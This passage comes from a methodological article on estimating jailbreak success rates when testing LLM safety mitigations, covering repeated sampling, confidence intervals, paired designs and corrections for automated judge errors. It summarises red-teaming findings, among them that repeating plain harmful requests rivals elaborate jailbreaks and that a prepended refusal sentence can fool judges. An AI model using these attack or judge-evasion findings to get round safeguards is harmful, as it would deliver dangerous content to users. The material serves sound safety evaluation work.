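The researchers then sent each of the 160 plain requests from Chu and colleagues' benchmark to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with the 31% Chu and colleagues reported for a single attempt. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that benchmark reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges and some of the requests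 were harmless, but it suggests that repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak.

A mitigation test with a large attempt budget should therefore include plain requests, repeated K times on both systems. With so many attempts, even a judge that rarely mistakes a failure for a success will add false successes, so testers also need the corrections in the next section.

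### Estimating the rate at a large budget

Testers who record the result of every attempt, without stopping at the first success, can calculate the rate for any smaller budget. If a request had s successes in M attempts, the probability that K attempts drawn at random from the M include at least one success is:

1 − C(M − s, K)/C(M, K)

Here C(M, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from M. For a request with 2 successes in 20 attempts, the formula gives an estimated 76% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Averaging these estimates over all requests gives an unbiased estimate of the attack success rate at K attempts. Using the observed 10% success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^K gives only 65% for the same request, and this shortcut's estimates are too low on average.

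The formula works only up to K = M, so a larger K requires extrapolation. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two extrapolation methods on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They ran each request 10,000 times to find the success rate at 1,000 attempts, then tried to predict that rate from 100 attempts per request.

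The naive method puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^K and averages the results. Its mean error was 12.04 percentage points, and it never overestimated the rate. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the method estimates p as zero and so predicts no successes in any number of further attempts.

The alternative method fits one Beta distribution to the results for all the requests together. Under such a distribution, the share of requests that still resist after K attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to K^(−a). The projection starts from the measured rate at n attempts:

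rate at K = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/K)^a

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, about 80% should succeed within 1,000 attempts. The method's mean error was 1.66 percentage points.

The result depends on the assumption that success rates across requests roughly follow a Beta distribution, which Feng and colleagues' checks supported in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1. The largest error was in one of these three, where the method predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

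A single Beta distribution also implies that every request will succeed eventually, which may be false for a system with a mitigation, since a filter can block some content every time. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share of unbreakable requests to the model, so that the success rate levels off below 100%. Otherwise, the projection could make a good filter look almost useless over many attempts. But after 100 failed attempts, a tester still can't tell whether a request never succeeds or succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so a claim that the rate has levelled off needs support from evidence about how the filter works.

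Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. They tested it on mathematics and science questions rather than jailbreaks, but the statistical problem is the same. When each question had at least as many recorded trials as the target budget, direct calculation was more accurate than the fitted model in all six comparisons. The model beat the naive method when they extrapolated further. With five trials on each of 30 tasks, their 95% intervals for results at 60 trials were 25 to 30 points wide. Testers who can run K attempts should therefore do so, and those who extrapolate should report an interval for each system.

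### Intervals for one rate

Once testers have fixed K, each request gives one result, success or failure, and the number of requests determines how precisely they can estimate the success rate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual textbook interval is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n requests. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed.

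Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. The intervals can also extend below 0% or above 100%, and when every attack fails they shrink to a single point, 0%. If the true rate is 10% and testers run 20 requests, every attack will fail in 12% of such tests. Mainly for this reason, the method's 95% intervals contain the true rate only about 88% of the time in this example.

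Standard software offers two better methods. The Wilson score interval includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes a candidate rate only if, at that rate, a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary.

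| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson score | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 9.9% to 50.1% | 14.5% to 51.9% | 11.9% to 54.3% |
| 20 of 200 | 5.8% to 14.2% | 6.6% to 14.9% | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |

### When no attack succeeds

If no requests succeed, testers can put an upper limit on the true success rate, though it may not be zero. If the true rate is p, all n requests fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no successes in 200 requests, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5%. This limit is slightly lower than those in the table because it allows for error in only one direction. To show with the same confidence that the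 rate is below 0.5%, they would need about 600 requests with no successes.

The limit applies only to the number of attempts per request used in the test. If the success rate is 1.5% with one attempt, it could be as high as 53% with fifty. A small baseline test is also uninformative when the system is already fairly safe. If none of 20 baseline requests succeeded, the true rate could still be anything up to about 14%, and the test could not show a reduction even if the mitigation were perfect.

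### Repeated attempts are not extra requests

Suppose testers make ten attempts on each of the 20 baseline requests and 60 of the 200 attempts succeed. If they treat the attempts as 200 independent results, the Wilson interval for the one-attempt rate runs from 24% to 37%. This is too narrow, because attempts on the same request tend to have the same result. For m attempts on each of n requests, the equivalent number of independent results is:

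nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same request. With the baseline Beta distribution from the earlier table, ρ is 0.5, so the 200 attempts provide as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 18% to 46%. Even unlimited attempts on these 20 requests would provide only as much information as 40 independent ones.

Requests on the same topic, or inside the same jailbreak template, cause a similar problem. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with groups of related questions and found that intervals that ignored the groups were too narrow. Clustered standard errors, a common correction, also failed when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave reliable intervals. A later section explains such models. For repeated attempts, a simpler solution is to record only whether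 each request succeeded within K attempts and to calculate the interval from the number of requests.

A few attempts per request are still useful for learning how much the requests differ. When Feng and colleagues compared three ways of spending about 800 attempts, the mean prediction error was lowest, at 2.98 points, with 80 requests and ten attempts each. It was 3.46 points with 40 requests and 20 attempts each, and 3.42 points with 159 requests and five attempts each.

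### A fixed set of requests or a wider population

How much uncertainty to report depends on which requests the claim covers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

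For a jailbreak test, a claim about a fixed set might be "the mitigation lowers the success rate on these 20 requests". The only uncertainty in that claim comes from the system responding differently to the same request on different attempts, and testers can make it as small as they like by running more attempts. A claim about chemical weapons requests in general adds uncertainty from having drawn these 20 requests and not others, which only more requests can reduce. In the example with ten attempts on each of 20 requests, the standard error of the one-attempt success rate is about 2.3 percentage points for the fixed set and 7.6 for chemical weapons requests in general.

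NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of language models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. It also notes that the usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across questions, is valid for claims about the population but too large for claims about the fixed benchmark. Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. In their tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, these gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy, but they require more assumptions.

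Most claims about mitigations concern the wider population of requests, since attackers will not limit themselves to the test set. Intervals for that population assume that testers drew the test requests from it at random.

### Intervals for the reduction

The variance of the absolute reduction is the sum of the variances of the two rates when the tests use separate requests:

p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁

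In the invented case this is 0.0105 + 0.00045, which gives a standard error of 10.5 points. The normal approximation puts the reduction between −0.5 and 40.5 points, so it cannot rule out a mitigation that does nothing. A better method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention but find harder to implement, is the hybrid score interval. It combines the Wilson limits for the two rates, from l₀ to u₀ for the baseline and from l₁ to u₁ for the mitigated system:

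lower limit = (p₀ − p₁) − √((p₀ − l₀)² + (u₁ − p₁)²)

upper limit = (p₀ − p₁) + √((u₀ − p₀)² + (p₁ − l₁)²)

This gives an interval of 3.8 to 42.2 points, which excludes zero. The evidence is weak when the interval includes zero under one method but not another. Testers should state which method they will use before they see the results.

For the relative reduction, the usual approach is to find an interval for the logarithm of the ratio p₁/p₀ and convert it back. If x₀ and x₁ are the numbers of successes, the standard error of the logarithm is:

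√(1/x₀ − 1/n₀ + 1/x₁ − 1/n₁)

The result here is 0.40, which puts the ratio between 0.15 and 0.73 and the relative reduction between 27% and 85%. The two separate intervals allowed a wider range of reductions, from zero to almost 90%. The narrower range is still approximate, and the formula doesn't work if either system has no successes.

### Dividing the tests between the two systems

In the invented case, 96% of the variance of the absolute reduction comes from the 20 baseline requests. Doubling the baseline test to 40 requests would cut the standard error by more than a quarter, while doubling the mitigated test would cut it by only about 1% and require ten times as many extra requests.

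| Baseline requests | Mitigated requests | Standard error of the absolute reduction | Standard error of the logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 10.5 points | 0.40 |
| 20 | 400 | 10.4 points | 0.37 |
| 40 | 200 | 7.5 points | 0.32 |
| 110 | 110 | 5.2 points | 0.32 |
| 133 | 87 | 5.1 points | 0.35 |
| 74 | 146 | 5.9 points | 0.31 |

The last three rows use 220 requests in total, the same as the original test. Testers who care most about the absolute reduction should send slightly more of them to the baseline, because a rate of 30% varies more from sample to sample than a rate of 10%. For the relative reduction, the best split sends about twice as many to the mitigated system as to the baseline, because a small rate is harder to measure in proportion to its size. An equal split is close to the best for both, and it doesn't require testers to guess the rates in advance.

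To plan for a margin of error of h on the absolute reduction, testers need about this many requests on each system:

3.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / h²

With success rates near 30% and 10%, a margin of 10 points takes about 115 requests on each system, and a margin of 5 points takes about 460. Testers who have no idea of the rates can use 50% for both, which gives the largest possible answer, about 190 requests on each system for a margin of 10 points. They should choose the number before the test, because ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable if testers check results along the way and stop when they like what they see. Likelihood ratios, which a later section covers, handle early stopping better.

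### Sending the same requests to both systems

Pairing the requests also makes the comparison more precise without adding requests, because it removes much of the effect of their varying difficulty.

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired results of this kind. It ignores requests with the same result on both systems and counts those that changed in each direction. If the mitigation makes no difference, a changed request is equally likely to have changed in either direction, so the two counts should differ only by chance. The estimated absolute reduction is the number of requests that succeeded only without the mitigation minus the number that succeeded only with it, all divided by the total number of requests.

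Even a paired test can be too small to show that a mitigation works. Suppose testers send the same 20 requests to both systems, and 6 succeed without the mitigation and 2 with it. In the most favourable case, four requests changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. If the mitigation had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and all four would go the same way 12.5% of the time. Even this result is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, which would require at least six changes, all in the same direction.

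*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used a paired design to study an unintended loss of safety in language models that send each token (a word or part of a word) through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Operators can make these models faster by using fewer experts per token. The researchers sent 472 harmful requests to each model before and after reducing the number of experts, both in plain words and inside jailbreaks. The table shows how often the judge's verdict changed for one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, including when they ran the unchanged model a second time.

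| Comparison with the original model's first run | Changed from safe to harmful | Changed from harmful to safe | Net change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experts, jailbreak telling the model not to refuse | 101 | 14 | +18.4 points |
| Fewer experts, plain requests | 14 | 14 | 0 points |
| Original model again, same jailbreak | 9 | 11 | −0.4 points |
| Original model again, plain requests | 4 | 5 | −0.2 points |

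With the jailbreak, the success rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. 101 requests changed from failure to success and 14 changed the other way, and chance would almost never produce a split that uneven. Because both versions of the model were tested on the same 472 requests, the standard error of the change is about 2.1 points. It would have been about 3.2 points with 472 different requests for each version, so pairing reduced the error more than doubling the number of requests would have.

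Testers should report changes in both directions. On the plain requests, the net change was zero, but 28 verdicts changed, compared with 9 between two runs of the original model. A mitigation could likewise block some attacks and enable others without changing the overall success rate.

The researchers also tested a remedy, which uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response. With it, the jailbreak's success rate on Qwen1.5-MoE was 0.6 points lower than on the original model. A small enough test will almost always produce a non-significant difference, so that alone could not show that the remedy had restored the original level of safety. The researchers therefore set a margin of 3 points in either direction and checked that the 90% interval for the change, −2.55 to 1.23 points, lay inside it.

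### Running the unchanged system again

Rerunning the unmitigated system shows how large a difference can appear when the system hasn't changed. Potraghloo and colleagues set their models to always choose the most probable token, which should give identical answers to identical prompts, but small differences in how the hardware processes batches of prompts still changed some responses. They ran each of seven original models four more times, with the requests in a different order, and compared every rerun with the first run under three forms of prompt. Up to 12.5% of the verdicts changed in any one of these 84 comparisons, but the overall success rate never moved by more than 2.75 percentage points. McNemar's test gave a significant result at the 5% level in four of the 84, about as many as chance alone would produce.

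Given this level of noise, the rise of 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE's success rate is clearly real, but a change of 2 points in a test of this size could be noise. Systems that sample their words at random will usually vary more between runs, so testers need to measure the noise in their own setup. A rerun measures only the variation on the same requests, so the interval still has to allow for the choice of requests.

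Rerunning the baseline can also show that the first result was off by chance. For another model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, all four reruns under the jailbreak had lower success rates than the first run, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Halving the number of experts raised the success rate by 13.8 points compared with the first run, and by 15.6 points compared with the average of all five runs. In a test of a mitigation, a baseline that was too high by chance would make the mitigation look better than it is. Testers should therefore run the baseline several times and use the average, whether or not the first result looks unusual.

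## Correcting both rates for the judge's mistakes

More requests, pairing and repeated baseline runs reduce the effect of chance on the measured rates, but they do not remove the bias that arises when the judge labels responses wrongly.

### From the measured rate to the true rate

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a judge that labels each response as a success or a failure. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. If p is the true attack success rate with one attempt per request, the measured rate will on average be:

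measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Testers who know both error rates can solve this equation for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* when the judge is a language model.

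Suppose the judge in the invented case has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.08 on both systems. The corrected baseline rate is (0.30 − 0.08)/0.82, or about 27%, and the corrected mitigated rate is (0.10 − 0.08)/0.82, or about 2.4%. About 16 of the 20 successes the judge counted on the mitigated system would then be false, compared with about one of the six on the unmitigated system.

When the error rates are equal on both systems, the measured absolute reduction is the true one multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the example, a true reduction of 24 points shrinks to the measured 20. The relative reduction suffers more, because false positives make up a much larger share of a low rate than of a high one. The corrected relative reduction is:

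(measured baseline rate − measured mitigated rate) / (measured baseline rate − FPR)

The TPR cancels out because a judge that misses the same share of successes on both systems lowers both rates by the same proportion. In the example, the correction raises the relative reduction from 67% to 91%. The table shows the results for other values of the FPR, with the TPR fixed at 0.90.

| FPR on both systems | Corrected baseline rate | Corrected mitigated rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
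|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 22 points | 67% |
| 0.02 | 32% | 9.1% | 23 points | 71% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 5.9% | 24 points | 80% |
| 0.08 | 27% | 2.4% | 24 points | 91% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 0% | 25 points | 100% |
| 0.12 | 23% | −2.6% | impossible | impossible |

If the judge's FPR were 0.10, false positives would account for every success it counted on the mitigated system. The relative reduction would then be 100% whatever the baseline rate was, so a tester could not use it to judge the size of the effect.

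Judge errors can also make the measured rate too low. Lee and colleagues show that the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when it is above. That threshold is 44% in the example, so the same judge would measure a true baseline of 86% as about 79%.

### How often judges are wrong

The cheapest judge to run is a program that counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared such a keyword judge with GPT-4 on 100 responses labelled by three experts. Both judges missed 13.2% of the successes, but the keyword judge counted 53.2% of the failures as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

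Errors on this scale could produce much of the gap that Nguyen and colleagues found for translated requests, where the keyword judge put the success rate at 96.0% and the language model put it at 2.7%. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 requests and three judges. The third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, put the translation attacks' success rate at 62.7%. The classifier was stricter than the language model on an attack that hides requests in layers of fiction, finding no successes where the language model put the rate at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated the judges against human labels, so these disagreements do not show which judge was right.

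*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares automated judges with human labels for 596 responses from the public benchmark HarmBench. The judges were the benchmark's own classifier and three small language models that were asked whether each response complied. The classifier caught 97% of the successful jailbreaks but flagged too many failures as successes. The language models, with one exception, rarely flagged a failure by mistake, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the successes. Gao had not tuned the language models' instructions, which may partly explain their poor results.

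Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judges on two sets of 400 and 330 human-labelled responses. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. The smaller set contained no refusals, and people had labelled 73 of its responses as successes. On that set, a judge from JailbreakBench, which asks a language model for a single verdict, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but people had labelled 35% of the responses it called successes as failures. A judge that called every response a failure would have agreed 78% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor guide. Each dataset's creators had also designed one of the six judges, which may have favoured those judges.

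The table gives error rates for several of these judges. Some of the rates are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the papers. The last column applies the rates to both systems in the invented case.

| Judge | Source | TPR | FPR | Corrected relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 0.87 | 0.53 | impossible |
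| GPT-4 | *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 0.87 | 0.05 | 79% |
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 0.97 | 0.16 | impossible |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Gao | 0.65 | 0.13 | impossible |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gao | 0.17 | 0.01 | impossible |
| JailbreakBench | Mu, set without refusals | 0.75 | 0.12 | impossible |
| JADES | Mu, set without refusals | 0.92 | 0.04 | 77% |

"Impossible" means that at least one corrected rate falls below 0% or above 100%. Apart from chance variation, a measured rate has to lie between the judge's FPR and its TPR, and most of these judges could not have produced both 30% and 10%. Testers who apply error rates from someone else's validation set to new responses will therefore often get impossible corrected rates.

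Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that judges performed much worse on responses to attacks. They attacked four open-weight models with five methods and had people label 6,642 of the responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges had an average accuracy only slightly better than chance. Accuracy also depended on the model under attack. On responses to plainly worded requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% for Gemma 27B.

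These accuracies do not apply to all responses, because the initial screening had removed the easy cases, such as plain refusals. For the same reason, testers should not use an FPR from such a sample in the correction, since it will be far higher than the FPR among all failures. But a measured success rate is the share of responses that are flagged, and more than three-quarters of the flagged responses in the sample were false positives.

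Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judges from different vendors and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of them confirmed it. An earlier panel of three in effect depended on a single vote, because one member confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it received. A varied panel can remove errors specific to one vendor's judge, but not errors that all the judges share. The five-judge panel also re-examined only responses that a faster judge had already flagged, so it could not recover any success that the faster judge had missed.

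### When the judge errs differently on the two systems

A mitigation can change the judge's error rates by changing what responses look like. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed on exactly half the requests to each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. If the only difference between the systems were that the first had a useless mitigation, a tester could report a 23% relative reduction in the success rate.

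Chouldechova and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which two judges often misclassified a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. In another study they cite, measured success rates fell as responses got longer, possibly because the judge's error rates vary with length.

Refusal training could lower the judge's TPR if it produces responses that open with a refusal and then answer anyway. Gao tested this by adding one sentence of refusal to the start of harmful answers that the judges had correctly flagged. The three language models used as judges then missed between 39% and 88% of these answers, while the HarmBench classifier missed 0.4%. If a language model like these were the judge, a mitigation that only taught the system to refuse before answering would appear to work. Schwinn and colleagues did not test any defences, but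 they warn that training a model to produce incoherent text when asked for harmful content may make judging harder still.

A filter that replaces harmful outputs with a fixed notice has the opposite effect on the correction. The judge will almost never mistake the notice for a success, so the FPR falls. Suppose the filter blocks 150 of the 200 responses in the invented case, and the judge flags 20 of the other 50. With the usual error rates, the corrected rate among those 50 is (0.40 − 0.08)/0.82, or 39%. That is about 19.5 real successes in 200 requests, or about 10%. The earlier figure of 2.4% was much lower because its calculation included false positives on blocked responses. Testers should count blocked responses as failures without consulting the judge, if nothing harmful reached the user before the block, and correct only the rest.

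In every row of the next table, the measured rates are 30% and 10%, and the judge's true and false positive rates on the unmitigated system are 0.90 and 0.08. The corrected baseline rate is therefore 27% throughout.

| What the mitigation does to responses | TPR and FPR on the mitigated system | Corrected mitigated rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in how they look | 0.90 and 0.08 | 2% | 91% |
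| Replaces three-quarters with a fixed notice | 0.90 and 0.014 | 10% | 64% |
| Makes many successes look evasive | 0.50 and 0.02 | 17% | 38% |
| Makes most successes look like refusals | 0.32 and 0.02 | 27% | under 1% |

The same test results fit a mitigation that removes nine-tenths of successful jailbreaks and one that removes almost none. The last row holds only if the judge misses about two-thirds of the successes on the mitigated system. Two of Gao's three language models missed a larger share than that even without an added refusal.

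### False positives over many attempts

The correction so far applies to one attempt per request. With K attempts, the judge has K chances to flag a request by mistake. If every attempt failed and the judge's mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − FPR)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an FPR of 1% would turn 39.5% of failed requests into apparent successes over 50 attempts. With an FPR of 8%, 57% would appear to succeed after only ten attempts.

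This can hide most of a mitigation's effect. If all requests are equally difficult, the measured rates give a relative reduction of only 33% at ten attempts, while the corrected one-attempt rates of 27% and 2.4% become 96% and 22%, a relative reduction of 77%. A judge may repeat the same verdict on similar responses to one request, and false positives would then build up more slowly than the formula implies.

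Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. The keyword judge found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of requests, and the language-model judge for 50%. One author read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Some of the keyword judge's successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

In a larger example from *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million responses from one small model. One flagged 4.4% and the other 0.3%. If all requests were equally difficult, an attacker would need about 15 attempts for an even chance of success at the higher rate and about 230 at the lower one. The judge with the lower rate was the HarmBench classifier, which had flagged too many failures in Gao's test, so a judge's strictness on one set of responses may not carry over to another.

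To correct a success rate over K attempts with the Rogan–Gladen formula, testers need the error rates of the whole procedure, counted by request, rather than the judge's error rates on single responses. As K grows, the share of failed requests with at least one false positive approaches 100%, and the judge's verdict stops distinguishing successes from failures.

A better method is to have people read the flagged responses to each request until they confirm a real success or have read them all, and to count the request as a success only if they confirm one. The test should continue after the first flag, because a false positive could otherwise end the attempts before a real success occurs. Schwinn and colleagues likewise recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. If an attack uses a judge to choose its most promising response, a different judge should score the result, since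 the attack may have found the first judge's mistakes instead of the model's weaknesses.

### Labelling responses from both systems

To measure a judge's error rates in a test, people need to label some of the responses themselves. The invented case has only 220 responses, so people could label them all instead of using the judge. In a larger test, they can label a random sample from each system, using the written success criterion and without knowing which system produced each response. At least two people should label each response, because people make some of the same mistakes as judges. Two annotators in Gao's study disagreed on 5 of 80 harmful responses, and in two of those cases the added refusal had misled one annotator.

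Sharing one set of labels between the systems takes less labelling but is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed the risk with two language models answering biology questions that had known answers. One model was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the judge was much worse at marking the more accurate model's answers, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09 compared with 0.38. The table shows the estimates with one of the two judges Fiedler used.

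| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered (PPI++), separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

With shared labels, the correction made the error worse and gave high confidence in the wrong direction. Separate labels removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, explained in the next part, got the direction right but overstated the difference. Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR for each system and then the gap between the two systems' values, but a small gap does not prove that sharing labels is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the gap included zero, yet the shared correction estimated a difference of −8.9 points, with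 an interval that excluded zero, when the true difference was 0.3 points.

The interval for a corrected rate has to allow for error in the estimated TPR and FPR as well as in the measured rate, q. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance, where n is the number of test responses and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled successes and failures:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

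Their recommended interval also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples. In simulations with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, it contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw judge verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

Suppose the testers in the invented case have labels for 100 successes and 100 failures from each system. The formula then gives standard errors of 12.8 points for the corrected baseline rate and 4.1 points for the corrected mitigated rate. Correcting the bias raises the estimated absolute reduction from 20 to 24 points, but it also makes the estimate less precise, raising its standard error from 10.5 to 13.4 points. With a normal approximation, the interval for the reduction is now −2 to 51 points.

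Nearly all of this uncertainty in the baseline comes from having only 20 requests, while 61% of it in the mitigated rate comes from the labels, almost entirely those on failures. To make the interval as short as possible, Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about (1/q − 1) × √(FPR/(1 − TPR)) failures for every success. In the example, this is about two failures per success on the unmitigated system and eight on the mitigated one. Testers can roughly estimate the error rates for this calculation from a pilot sample of about ten successes and ten failures.

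When the success rate is low, it may be better to use human labels to estimate the rate directly than to correct the judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues compared the corrected estimate with one based only on human labels. Both used the same number of human labels, and the corrected estimate also used unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge is right on 90% of successes and 90% of failures, the corrected estimate is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 2.4%, the judge would have to be right about 98% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise. Using a judge can therefore improve the estimate of the baseline rate but make the estimate of the mitigated rate less precise than human labels alone would.

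### Choosing an estimator

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the measured rate without estimating the TPR or FPR. People label a random sample of responses from the system, and testers subtract the judge's average error in that sample from the measured rate. If the measured rate is 10%, and in a sample of 100 the judge flags 11 responses while people find 4 successes, the corrected rate is 10% − 7% = 3%. A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

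corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full test − judge's rate in the sample)

Testers choose λ to minimise the variance. If the judge is no better than chance, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends on the human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen estimator has no such safeguard, and its errors grow as TPR − FPR shrinks.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on people's choices between answers from pairs of chatbots, with labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on each kind of response, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were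 about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

PPI++ is the better choice when there are labels for a fresh random sample of responses from each system under test. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates are biased if successes are more or less common in the labelled set than in the test set. Rogan–Gladen remains valid in that situation, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both sets. It therefore suits an older set of labels, or one chosen to contain many successes, if there is good reason to think that the error rates carry over.

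For a mitigated system with few successes, a third design uses the labels more efficiently. People read every flagged response and a random sample of the others, and testers calculate:

p = q × (share of flagged responses that are real successes) + (1 − q) × (share of unflagged responses that are real successes)

Suppose 5 of the 20 flagged responses on the mitigated system are real successes, and people find none among 60 of the 180 unflagged ones. The estimated success rate is then 5 in 200, or 2.5%. But finding none in 60 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 5% among the unflagged responses, so missed successes could add roughly 4.5 points.

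Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction. They multiply the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This leaves out real successes that the judge misses. It also fails for mitigation tests if testers use one precision figure for both systems, because the figure cancels in the ratio and the relative reduction stays at 67%. Precision depends on how common real successes are, so it differs between the two systems. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.08, it is about 80% on the unmitigated system and 22% on the mitigated one.

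### When the error rates are uncertain or the correction fails

Testers with few labels may only be able to say that the error rates probably lie within certain limits. They can then calculate the reduction at those limits. Suppose the TPR is between 0.80 and 0.95 and the FPR is between 0.02 and 0.08. If both systems share the same error rates, the relative reduction in the invented case is between 71% and 91%. If the error rates can differ between the systems, it is between 59% and 94%. Neither range includes sampling error.

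Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such limits into the estimate. Their method finds the true rate, TPR and FPR that make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable, considering only values of TPR and FPR within the limits. They set the limits from the labelled sample, using a range with a 75% probability of containing each of the two rates. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike. A version that separates responses by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The estimate is biased if the true TPR and FPR lie outside the limits. A Bayesian model can instead give TPR and FPR prior distributions and estimate them jointly with the attack success rates.

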